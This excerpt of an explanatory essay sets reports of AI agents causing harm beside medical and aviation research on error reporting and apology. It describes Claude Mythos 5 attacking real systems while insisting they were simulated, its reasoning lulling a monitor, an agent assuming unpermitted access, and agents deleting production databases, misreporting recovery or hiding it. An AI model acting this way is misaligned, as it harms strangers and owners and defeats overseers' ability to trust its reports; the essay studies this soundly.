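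One of the three moments of recognition came at action 81, when the model ran into PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups and wrote that it "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack on real people's software and wouldn't be okay. It then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated, and continued. Later, when security companies' scanners installed the package, it assumed they were scripted actors in the exercise.

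Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Early on, around the time it committed to the upload, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. The rate was about 60% until roughly action 170 and about 15% by action 250. It was close to zero by the time the model published the package, more than a thousand actions later, when harm was most likely.

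The software twice summarised the context to save space. The rate fell to almost nothing after the first summary, then jumped to about 40% after the second and settled around 30%. Because the two summaries had opposite effects, this is only weak evidence that a model judges its own actions more accurately once it has lost some of its earlier arguments.

The answers also depended on who would read them. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't see, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic suggests that the model holds back such concerns when communicating with people. The company doesn't consider the effect large, and even in private the model usually denied the possibility of harm. Still, this is a bad sign for disclosure, because the people an agent has harmed are the kind of reader the model was less forthcoming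 with.

When the model admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or cut back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When pressed, it dismissed that estimate as a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

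### Clearer evidence, same actions

So far this looks like a problem of perception, which better evidence might solve. To test that, Anthropic replayed parts of the run with edited tool outputs. Some edits made it clearer that the system was real, for instance by adding realistic certificate details, and others made the system look fake.

One set of replays started just before the model committed to the upload. The model's reasoning included the possibility that the target was real in about 11% of replays with the original evidence and 88% with the stronger evidence. But the model acted outside its permitted area in about 45% of replays whether it saw the original evidence, the stronger evidence, or evidence that the target was fake. When replays started earlier, before the model had done anything harmful, it acted outside that area in between 74% and 89% of them, whatever the evidence. In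 one replay, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

This is the most troubling result in the assessment. Clearer evidence changed how the model described the situation but not what it did. People who give an agent better tools for detecting harm assume that it will act on the danger it sees. A company that checked only what the model wrote would have concluded that the clearer evidence had worked.

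A milder reading is that the model suspected the situation might be real but may have thought the chance was small enough to ignore. When Anthropic asked it after these replays whether real people or systems might be affected, it said they might be in 17% of cases with the stronger evidence and 10% without it, and the margins of error overlapped. But ignoring even a small chance that the targets are real is still reckless when the action is an attack on strangers' computers.

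One edit did work. Anthropic added a line to the tool output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulation or a replica, and the model then never uploaded the package by its planned route. In 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package, but this at least suggests that it was avoiding a target it accepted as real. But real systems almost never come with such a label, so an agent has to infer that they are real from the kind of evidence that Mythos 5 explained away.

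Reminders had a similar limit. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without this reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing it had read, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. That rate fell to 55% after one turn of the model's own activity, 45% after two and 40% after three, which Anthropic calls a momentum effect. A warning at the start of a long task is therefore a poor substitute for one immediately before a dangerous step.

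Claude Opus 4.7, which was responsible for another of the incidents, made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that it had permission to attack it. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, since the model already believed this. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a firm note in the user's message cut it to zero. Asking the model who had granted permission worked far better than asking whether it had permission. It answered yes to the general question 75% of the time, but when Anthropic then asked who exactly had granted permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

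### How much weight the measurements can bear

Anthropic acknowledges that its methods have weaknesses. It most trusts what the model writes in its reasoning and how it answers questions, mainly because researchers have more experience with these kinds of evidence. But models don't write down everything that influences them, and small changes in the wording of a question changed the answers. Replays can't reproduce the original environment perfectly. They also start from a transcript in which the model may already have been misbehaving, so some of the bad behaviour in a replay may just continue what came before.

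Anthropic also checked the model's internal activity for doubts that the model hadn't written down, using a tool that turns this activity into text descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions (19%) at which the model called its environment simulated, the description suggested that the environment was real. This might mean the model partly recognized that it was real, but the descriptions are sometimes wrong, and Anthropic calls this evidence weak. Anthropic found no sign that the model was lying in its reasoning.

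Other language models did most of the grading, and people couldn't check every grade, so Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as 13% against 27%, than in any single rate. It also regards Mythos 5 as an outlier. The detailed measurements come from a single run of one model, and that run was chosen because it went badly. The run was also part of an exercise that asked the model to attack something. An agent that has deleted a user's files can't use such an exercise as an excuse, and might admit the harm much sooner.

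In August, the company called the problem "motivated reasoning" in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. By September it preferred "biased reasoning", which leaves open whether there was a motive. The change seems wise, since the evidence shows that the reasoning leaned in one direction, but not why.

Newer models seem to do better. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 read the Mythos 5 transcript and acknowledged almost every time that its reasoning was biased, while Mythos 5 itself did so in about 23% of its answers. But the newer models were judging another model's work, which Khullar's results suggest is easier. That can't fully explain the gap, because Mythos 5 acknowledged bias in only about 37% of its answers about another model's transcript. Training that reduced the bias probably accounts for some of the improvement.

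Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs. This time the testers had deliberately given it internet access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better in such tests. The models may have improved, or they may have noticed that they were being tested. In Anthropic's own simulations, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

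### People do something similar

Psychologists have long known that people keep investing in a failing plan partly because they started it. Khullar and colleagues cite this research and the finding that people remember the options they chose as better than they were. People also tend to attribute their successes to ability and their failures to circumstances, which psychologists call self-serving bias.

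It isn't clear whether models judge themselves more or less kindly than people do. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) describes a game in which two partners share the credit for a harvest and the blame for a capture. People in the safer position claimed about 47% of the credit but accepted only 30% of the blame. AI agents in that position divided credit and blame almost equally, but they chose the midpoint of the scale in 74% of trials, so they may have been avoiding the question. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), by contrast, models judged identical outputs differently depending on who had produced them, and the effect was stronger than it is in people.

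Comparing models to people can mislead if it suggests a shared cause. A surgeon who defends a bad decision may be protecting their reputation or their sense of competence. These experiments don't show that a model has anything similar to protect. It may only be continuing a text whose author has already decided that everything is fine. In both cases, someone designing a safeguard has to decide who else should review the action.

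### A reviewer with a fresh context

The obvious remedy is to use a different judge, or at least the same model in a new conversation. Much of the evidence above supports this. GPT-5 separated good patches from bad almost perfectly when it was given its own code in a new conversation, and copies of Mythos 5 identified most of the signs that the working model had explained away. Khullar and colleagues consider the failures they found relatively easy to avoid in this way. However, a new conversation takes more computation because it has to repeat work that a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse.

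But a fresh context doesn't help much if it includes the agent's own arguments. As described earlier, the reasoning of Mythos 5 misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a separate Claude model. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when it could see that reasoning, but about 50% when Anthropic removed it and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results. The monitor had taken none of the actions itself, so it was lenient because the reasoning convinced it, not because it was staying consistent with its own earlier behaviour.

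People can also trust a model's explanation of its own actions too readily. In July, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) goes further, arguing that the reviewer should see only what outside systems have recorded, never the agent's account of what it did. That would have helped with Mythos 5 but hurt in another of the incidents, in which an internal research model broke into a stranger's system. The monitor flagged none of the tool calls or results, perhaps because the harm was hard to see from them. It would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't eventually noticed the harm and written about it.

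An agent's reasoning can hide a harm or be the only thing that reveals one, so it would be sensible to review the case twice. The first reviewer would see the user's instructions, the actions and the results, and the second would see the reasoning as well. If either raised a concern, it would stand, so the agent's explanation couldn't cancel the first reviewer's findings. Somebody would have to test whether the additional harms this caught were worth the extra false alarms it would produce.

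The first reviewer needs the user's instructions, because a command that deletes 7,332 files looks alarming to someone who doesn't know the user asked for it. In the deleted-files case, the script's log and the instruction to leave the original environment alone would together have been enough to reveal the harm.

An outside reviewer can also be too harsh. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) describes a pattern psychologists first found in people. Those who act tend to blame a failure on the situation, while those who watch tend to blame the person who acted. Language models show a similar split when they play the two roles, and asking them to reflect on their answers or criticise each other's often fails to remove it. If an agent blames the damage on a faulty tool and the reviewer blames the agent's carelessness, a third opinion may not settle the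 matter, but running the tool again on a harmless copy might.

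## Reporting, disclosure and apology in medicine

Once a reviewer has established that an agent caused a harm, somebody has to tell the people who need to know. In hospitals, staff have two duties to do this. They report the harm to the hospital so that it can prevent similar ones, and they disclose the harm to the patient, who may need more treatment, an explanation or money.

Fixing the immediate problem fulfils neither the duty to report an error nor the duty to disclose it to the patient. For *Blackbox error management* (2023), Bodek, Pommée and colleagues interviewed 72 German doctors and dentists who work outside hospitals. One described a patient who received twice the intended dose of hydromorphone, a strong opioid, because somebody had written it down wrongly. The practice noticed only when she came back for another prescription after a hospital stay, and the doctor couldn't tell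 whether the overdose had put her there. The practice corrected the new prescription, which protects her from another double dose. But the practice would still need to find out how the wrong figure got onto the prescription, and to tell her that her hospital stay might have been avoidable.

### Why clinicians stay silent

Most clinicians accept a duty to disclose errors. When Lauris Kaldjian and colleagues (2007) surveyed American doctors and trainees, 97% said they would tell a patient about a hypothetical error that caused minor harm, but only 41% had ever disclosed a real one. Part of that gap may be respondents who had never made such an error, but 19% admitted that they had made one and not disclosed it.

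In *Medical errors; causes, consequences, emotional response and resulting behavioral change*, Bari, Khan and Rathore (2016) asked 130 trainee children's doctors in Lahore about the most significant error of their training. About 70% had told a colleague on duty and 57% had told the senior doctor on the case, but only 15 trainees (11%) had told the patient or family. Many of the errors were minor or near misses, which families don't always need to hear about. But 24 caused permanent injury or a threat to life, and even if all 15 disclosures concerned these serious errors, trainees did not tell the patient or family about at least nine of them.

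Fear is one reason clinicians don't report harm. For *Risks to the clinician of risk management* (2025), Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues listened to 38 British mental-health staff discuss decisions about admitting patients to hospital. The staff mentioned 64 past or possible consequences of these decisions. Sixty were bad, and 52 fell on the clinician, who might face a coroner's court or an internal investigation. The discussions weren't about reporting, but clinicians who expect an investigation to hurt them have a reason not to report something that could start one.

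Shame also keeps people from disclosing their errors. In Lahore, 27 trainees said they had told nobody because of fear, guilt or embarrassment. They were also more likely to say they now avoided similar patients and ordered more tests. Mahat, Rafferty and colleagues (2022), in *Negative emotions experienced by healthcare staff following medication administration errors*, found similar feelings in incident reports from England and Wales. One person who had given 210 mg of an antibiotic instead of 120 mg wrote, "I am so devastated about this". Because these people did report their errors, their accounts can't show how often shame stops others from reporting.

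Staff also lack time. Another report in the same collection describes a blood thinner given to the wrong patient on an "extremely busy" ward. When a ward is busy enough to cause an error, staff will also struggle to find half an hour to report it.

Finally, clinicians disagree about what counts as a reportable incident. Some of the German dentists reserved the term "critical incident" for emergencies such as a cardiac arrest after a local anaesthetic. Another dentist said that pulling out the wrong tooth was "no problem", because the practice would provide a free implant. In *Exploring multidimensional determinants of medication error reporting in China*, a doctor was unsure how to report a medication error at their hospital, which had a procedure for adverse events but no dedicated system for medication errors. American hospital administrators similarly told HHS OIG that when staff don't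 report a harm, it is usually because they don't see it as reportable.

Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, add that most harm comes from teams working in faulty systems rather than from one person's action. This makes it easy for each team member to assume that someone else should speak.

An AI agent doesn't have to fear a coroner and can write a report in seconds, but like clinicians, it can be unsure which incidents to report. A clear list would help both.

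### Why a low count can be a bad sign

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reports that, among eight hospital units, those whose members rated their nurse manager and their team more highly had higher rates of detected drug errors. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, had expected well-led teams to make fewer errors. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

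Edmondson then sent a second researcher to observe and interview the staff, without telling him what she had found or suspected. In the two units that reported the most mistakes, nurses described documenting mistakes as natural and normal, and said the drugs were so toxic that no one could be afraid to speak up. In the punitive units, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), managers tended to wear business suits, and a nurse who had made a mistake said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old".

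Edmondson concluded that the recorded error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. If one unit makes 20 errors a month and records 15, while another makes 40 and records 4, a manager who looks only at the records would think the second unit is safer, even though it makes twice as many errors.

Eight units are a small sample, and nobody knows how many errors each one really made. The better-led units might also have treated sicker patients who needed more drugs. People also don't always report more where they feel safer. *Psychological safety and patient safety*, a review, describes a study of cancer radiotherapy staff in which professions that felt less safe speaking up used the reporting system more than physicians did. A team that reports many errors therefore isn't necessarily open, though a low count is still only weak evidence of safety.

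Staff at the University of Michigan's health system reported 2,660 incidents in the 2001 financial year and 15,650 in 2008, after the system had begun disclosing its errors to patients. Staff were probably reporting a larger share of incidents, since care can't plausibly have become six times worse, especially as lawsuits fell over the same period. However, reports had already risen from 360 in 1998 to 1,585 in 1999, before the disclosure programme began, so the programme can't explain the whole increase.

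A company that runs AI agents could make the same mistake as the manager with the prize. If its agents report fewer harms after an update, they may be causing fewer or admitting fewer. The company can find out which by searching transcripts from before and after the update.

### Just culture

A just culture lets staff report errors safely without excusing recklessness. Managers base their response on the choice a person made, not on how badly the patient was hurt. In the version that David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, popularized in 2001, managers console someone who made an unintentional error, coach someone who made a risky choice, and discipline someone who was reckless.

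Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug. If the nurse reached for the right vial but picked up a similar one beside it, that is a slip. The manager should console the nurse and store the two drugs apart. If the nurse skipped the barcode check because the scanner is slow and everyone skips it, that is a risky choice that had stopped seeming risky. The manager should explain the danger and replace the scanner. If the nurse knew that the drug was probably wrong and gave it anyway to finish the shift on time, that is reckless and deserves discipline.

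A patient might die from a slip and be unharmed by a reckless act, and a manager who knows the outcome will find it hard to judge only the choice. The line between risky and reckless is also a matter of opinion, and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that who has the power to draw it matters more than where it falls. Staff who don't trust that person still have a reason to keep quiet about mistakes.

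The German interviews show how much practices differ. One doctor said that when somebody at the weekly meeting asks who was responsible for an error, the others interrupt because they want to know why it happened. A dentist described severely reprimanding the person responsible, then telling the team at a meeting that these things happen and that they should pay more attention next time, neither of which changes what caused the error.

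In *Hospital Climate and Peer Report Intention on Adverse Medical Events*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 503 health professionals in China about reporting their colleagues' adverse events. Those in hospitals that dealt with such events constructively were more willing to report, but they were also more inclined to attribute events to individuals. This complicates the idea that people report more when they blame the system instead. Willingness was also higher when a bonus was promised. The survey measured only what people said they would do, and its findings may not apply to reporting oneself.

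### Aviation's reporting system

Aviation has gone further than medicine in protecting people who report. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

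The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, pays for it, but NASA runs it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which has no power over their licences. Its analysts can phone the reporter with questions. They then remove all identifying details, add the report to a public database, and send out warnings about urgent hazards.

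The FAA promises not to use these reports to punish the people who sent them. If it learns of a violation some other way, such as from radar, a pilot who reported it within ten days can normally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although the finding that the pilot broke a rule still stands. This applies only if the pilot broke the rule by accident, did not show a lack of competence, and had no other violation in the previous five years. Reports about crimes and accidents get no protection.

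So the protection covers roughly the acts that would go unpunished in a just culture, but fixed rules define it instead of a manager's discretion. But once NASA has removed the names, nobody can ask the reporter new questions. And because reporting is voluntary, the database can't show how often anything happens or whether flying is getting safer.

The system also does nothing about disclosure, so passengers whose plane came close to a mountain may never hear about it. That may be tolerable when nobody was hurt, but an injured patient needs to know what happened.

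### A disclosure programme, step by step

According to *The power and pain of words*, American hospitals have been under pressure to tell patients about harm from their care since 2001, when the Joint Commission, which accredits them, began to require it. Some have set up communication-and-resolution programmes to replace the traditional response, in which defence lawyers tell the doctor not to talk to the patient.

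The heart-failure patient from earlier, who went home on furosemide without an early blood test and came back with damaged kidneys, can illustrate the steps. Someone from the hospital first talks to the patient, usually within a day or so after the hospital discovers the harm. They describe what is known, admit what isn't, explain the next treatment, and promise to investigate. They shouldn't guess at the cause, because a wrong guess will be hard to take back.

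The hospital then investigates. At Michigan, experienced risk managers with clinical backgrounds lead the investigation and stay in contact with the patient. Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* that investigators who focus on safety and don't have to wait for a lawsuit are more likely to find dangerous systems or badly behaved colleagues. In this case, they would ask who should have ordered the test and why nobody did.

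Next, the hospital explains its findings to the patient. If the care fell short, it apologises, accepts responsibility and offers compensation without waiting for the patient to sue. It also changes whatever allowed the error, perhaps by making the discharge software prompt for a blood test whenever a doctor prescribes furosemide. Some programmes also support the staff involved. David Mayer's abstract in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination and Implementation* lists "care for the care team" as part of the programme that MedStar Health introduced in ten hospitals.

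If the investigation finds that the care was reasonable, the hospital explains why and expresses sympathy but doesn't offer money. The patient who had a stroke during a necessary and properly performed angiography would probably get this response. If a patient files a claim anyway, Michigan defends itself vigorously.

*Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) found that 91% of the events in the programmes it studied didn't qualify for compensation. HealthyWomen's *Apologies go long way when medical errors occur* puts the total at 989 events, but wrongly calls them all mistakes. The median payment was $75,000, and 5% of events led to a malpractice claim or lawsuit.

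Hospitals find it harder to pay compensation, the step that costs them most, than to explain and apologise. *Case Outcomes in a Communication-and-Resolution Program in New York Hospitals* reports that the hospitals handled events well when the care had been adequate, but were less consistent about offering compensation when it hadn't.

### Michigan and Massachusetts

Hospitals have long worried that admitting errors will lead to many more lawsuits. The University of Michigan's health system began admitting fault and offering compensation in July 2001, and had fully implemented the programme by February 2003. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared the years before and after, using 1,131 claims the health system received between mid-1995 and September 2007.

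| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

Total liability costs as a share of the health system's revenue fell by 59%. Nearly all of the savings came from lawsuits. Neither the number nor the cost of claims that never became lawsuits fell by a statistically significant amount. The count of claims included those the hospital itself started by telling a patient about an error, which makes the overall fall more impressive.

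But a before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without the programme. Michigan had limited some malpractice damages in a 1994 law, and claims reported by the state's commercial insurers also declined from 2000 to 2007. The researchers had no comparison hospitals. They point out that the health system's own claim rate was flat until the programme began, and that its actuaries had expected it to stay flat. By 2008, costs were about 39% below the actuaries' forecast. The forecast partly makes up for the lack of comparison hospitals, but it could have been wrong for many reasons.

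The number of patients who received compensation fell from about 53 a year to 32, which could be a bad sign. Perhaps fewer were injured, or more were satisfied with an explanation. But the hospital may also not have disclosed every error, and Kachalia and colleagues can't rule that out. Michigan is unusual because the university employs nearly all the doctors, owns the insurance company and usually settles in its own name. Doctors elsewhere may be less willing to admit fault if they are independent and a settlement would put their names in a national database of malpractice payments. Richard Boothman, who ran the programme, also co-wrote the study.

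The later Massachusetts study, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), compared trends at four hospitals that introduced a programme with trends at similar hospitals that didn't. It found that trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four after the programme began. It found no significant change in other trends, and no hospital's trends got worse.

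LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023), in *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program*, dispute nearly all of this, although they favour such programmes and have studied one themselves. They argue that the comparison hospitals were a poor match, because their costs were already following different trends before the programme began. They also object that the original study found a significant improvement at a hospital with the programme and no significant change at the comparison hospitals, and wrongly concluded from this that the two differed significantly. For defence costs, the trend improved by 0.131 at one hospital with the programme and by 0.058 at the comparison hospitals, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.25).

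Their other objection is that the original study concentrated on trends and left out a jump in costs when the programme started. They estimate that compensation costs at one hospital roughly tripled at once, relative to the comparison hospitals, and for four and a half years stayed at least double what they would otherwise have been. That is longer than one would expect if early offers had only brought forward payments that patients would have won later.

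The critics worked from published tables because the raw data are confidential. In *Reply to LeCraw, Montanera, and Mroz on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (2023), Yitshak-Sade, Kachalia and colleagues answer that the critics' method doesn't suit the original study's questions and gives inaccurate results. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the raw data. The Massachusetts study therefore only weakly supports the claim that disclosure costs nothing, and the Michigan evidence shows only that one large health system disclosed errors for years without its liability costs rising.

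Neither study measured whether patients were better off. *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm* reports that hospitals apply these programmes inconsistently and still need standard measures of how well they work. An injured patient should hear the truth even if it costs the hospital money, so the financial results mainly matter for persuading hospitals to try the programmes.

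### Laws that protect the word "sorry"

Between 1999 and 2015, 39 American states adopted apology laws, which prevent a patient's lawyer from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. Legislators hoped that doctors would apologise more and patients would sue less. Most of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy, so "I'm sorry this happened" is protected but "I'm sorry, I gave you the wrong dose" may not be.

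McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, tested the idea with data from a large malpractice insurer. The data covered about 90% of American doctors in one specialty from 2004 to 2011 and included claims that ended without a payment, which public records leave out. The researchers can't name the specialty because of the insurer's confidentiality rules.

Apology laws did not substantially change how often patients filed claims against doctors who regularly performed surgery, or the average payment. For doctors who didn't perform surgery, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. McMichael and colleagues suggest that surgical patients are more likely to know the risks already. A patient whose doctor chose the wrong drug may not know that anything went wrong until the doctor apologises. The law keeps the apology out of court, but the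 patient can then look for other evidence.

An apology without an explanation can also make people angrier. Advisory Board (2019) quotes the researchers' warning that patients may doubt the sincerity of a doctor who can't fully explain the error. The researchers think training would help, and the doctors in successful disclosure programmes had probably received some.

The study measured the effect of apology laws rather than apologies, so it can't show how many doctors apologised because of a law or what they said. It also covers only one specialty, and earlier research on apology laws had mixed results. In *The Failure of “Sorry”* (2018), McMichael looked at more than 1.6 million hospital stays for heart attacks and found that apology laws were associated with longer stays. He also found some evidence of higher death rates, but it is hard to see how a rule about courtroom evidence would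 raise death rates among heart patients, so that result needs confirmation.

More claims aren't necessarily a failure, either, though they will disappoint legislators who wanted fewer lawsuits. If an apology alerts a patient to real malpractice, the patient can seek money they were always owed. McMichael and colleagues advise doctors not to apologise outside a disclosure programme. That may be sound advice for avoiding lawsuits, but it doesn't justify keeping the facts from a patient.

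An apology law changes only what a jury may hear. It doesn't require anyone to contact the patient, investigate, explain, pay or prevent the next injury, all of which the Michigan programme did. Apology laws failed and the Michigan programme succeeded, but neither result is much evidence about the other approach. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, a review, groups the two together and reports mostly favourable results for the group, which hides the difference between them.

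### England's duty of candour

After an inquiry into appalling care at hospitals in Mid Staffordshire, the government made disclosure compulsory in England by creating a legal duty of candour. The duty has applied to National Health Service bodies since November 2014 and to other registered providers of health and social care since April 2015.

The duty applies when something unintended or unexpected during care causes, or could cause, harm above a certain level, whether or not anyone made a mistake. The provider must tell the patient or family in person as soon as it reasonably can, give a true account of what it knows, say what it will investigate, apologise, and follow up in writing. A provider that fails to notify the patient commits a criminal offence, but the maximum fine is only £2,500. The duty falls on the organisation. Doctors and nurses have a separate professional duty to be open,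 which their regulators enforce.

The regulations define an apology as "an expression of sorrow or regret", so a provider can comply without accepting responsibility. Under a separate law from 2006, an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence, so in principle English hospitals are free to say more than the minimum.

In November 2024, the government published the responses to a review of the duty. Many respondents thought that providers applied it inconsistently, and some said it was becoming a box-ticking exercise. People with bad experiences were probably more likely to respond, so the review can't show how often providers comply. But the complaints are believable, since it is much easier to check that a hospital sent a letter than that the letter was honest. In September 2025, the government introduced a bill to place a wider duty of candour on public authorities.

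### What goes into an apology

The psychiatrist Aaron Lazare and others have divided apologies into parts. Their lists differ somewhat in wording but include acknowledging what happened, accepting responsibility, explaining the cause, expressing regret and offering repair.

In the furosemide case, the hospital would acknowledge that it sent the patient home without arranging a blood test, that the patient's kidneys were injured as a result, and that arranging the test was its job. If the investigation found that the ward had assumed the heart clinic would arrange it, the hospital would explain that. Then it would say it is sorry, pay for the extra treatment, and describe what it has changed. If the hospital expressed only regret, the patient would not learn what went wrong or who was responsible.

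Roy Lewicki, Beth Polin and Robert Lount (2016) tested which parts of an apology matter most. They asked 755 people to judge apologies from an accountant who had filed a client's tax return incorrectly. Accepting responsibility mattered most, followed by an offer of repair. Regret, an explanation and a promise to do better came next, and a request for forgiveness mattered least. Apologies worked less well when the accountant had knowingly broken the rules than when the cause was incompetence.

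Jennifer Robbennolt (2003) tested whether a partial apology is better than none. Her participants imagined that a cyclist had hit and injured them, and then all considered the same settlement offer. Some read that the cyclist hadn't apologised. Others read that the cyclist was sorry they were hurt and hoped they would feel better soon. A third group read that the cyclist was sorry and also admitted being at fault.

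| Apology | Would accept | Would reject | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| Sympathy only | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Sympathy and responsibility | 73% | about 13% | about 13% |

A full apology made people much more willing to settle. Sympathy alone made them less likely to either reject or accept the settlement offer, and left many undecided. In a larger follow-up, sympathy alone tended to backfire when the injury was severe or the other person was clearly at fault, which are the cases where an apology matters most. Telling participants whether the apology would be admissible in court made little difference.

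Most apology laws protect the kind of apology that works badly, which may partly explain why the laws disappoint. But the participants were reading about a bicycle accident, and in the first experiment only a few dozen people read each version of the apology. They weren't in pain, they knew what had happened, and they had no long relationship with the cyclist. A patient who has trusted a doctor for years may care more about whether the doctor is telling the truth than about the exact wording of the apology.

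## What an agent should say after causing harm

When an agent deletes something, the owner often hears about it from the agent first. They have to decide from that one message whether to look for a backup, call a colleague or start the work again, so at that point an accurate message matters more than a good apology. In three widely reported deletions, the agents all admitted what they had done, but some of their other statements were wrong.

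### Replit, PocketOS and a professor's notes

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent wasn't supposed to change anything, but it deleted his live database. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent appeared to cover this up and confessed only "when pushed". The agent then wrote that it had "panicked" and "destroyed all production data".

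According to Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY, the agent also told him that a rollback (returning the project to an earlier saved state) was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway, and it worked. The Stack quotes a passage, apparently from Replit's documentation, that describes rollbacks as covering database changes, so the agent could have looked this up. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or didn't know a rollback was possible. He would have lost the data if he had believed it, and the engineer Vanlightly thinks he was lucky to have ignored the agent.

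In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Trade reports disagree about whose agent it was. Anysphere developed Cursor, the coding tool involved, and Anthropic made the model it was reportedly running, Claude Opus 4.6. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, mistakenly writes that Anthropic operates Cursor. Railway hosted the database, as the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page states.

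The agent was working on a test copy of the system when it ran into a mismatch in login details. It found an access token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains, and used it to delete a Railway storage volume in nine seconds. PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that nobody at the company knew the token could do this. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so the agent deleted those too, and the newest backup Crane could recover was three months old.

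When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it answered, "I violated every principle I was given", and listed its failings, according to Live Science. Mallett adds that it called deleting a volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", but Railway had restored the data two days later. Calling the deletion irreversible was partly excusable, because Railway's engineers wrote, in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware, that such deletions ran immediately "with no way to undo it". But Railway also keeps disaster backups, which the agent apparently didn't consider.

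The third case had the best disclosure. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described asking Claude to update the page numbers in some old class notes and then going to lunch. According to IT之家's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), he returned to a message from Claude saying it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a set of class notes from 2023, which he hadn't yet noticed were missing. It had found one wrong page reference but hadn't edited the notes. Claude asked whether he could restore the files through Dropbox or wanted it to try.

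Baude recovered everything from Dropbox, so whether Claude was right about recovery depends on the translation. In IT之家's Chinese version, Claude said the files had not yet been restored, while in the Polish version in PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), it said nobody could restore them. The Chinese version fits better with the question about Dropbox, which would be odd to ask about files that were gone for good.

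All three owners got their data back, although one agent had ruled that out and another had called its action irreversible. Users should therefore be especially skeptical when an agent says nothing can be done, and should try the obvious remedies before accepting it.

### What the message should contain

The lists medicine uses to describe the parts of an apology are a reasonable start, but someone who has just lost their files needs answers to four practical questions. An agent can check much of each answer before it writes to them.

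| Question | What the agent can check | What it may invent |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The commands it ran and their results | Steps that have dropped out of its context |
| What is lost? | A list of files or records from before and after | That it lost "everything", or nothing important |
| What caused it? | The command that did the damage, and the access that allowed it | Why it chose that command |
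| What can be done? | Documentation, backups, a trial on a copy | That recovery is certain or impossible |

In a case from December 2025, Claude gave a good account of why Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac (quoted in Willison, 2025). Claude had read the user's log and found a command that was meant to delete three folders but had "~/" on the end, which stands for the user's entire home directory. Anyone could confirm this by reading the same line.

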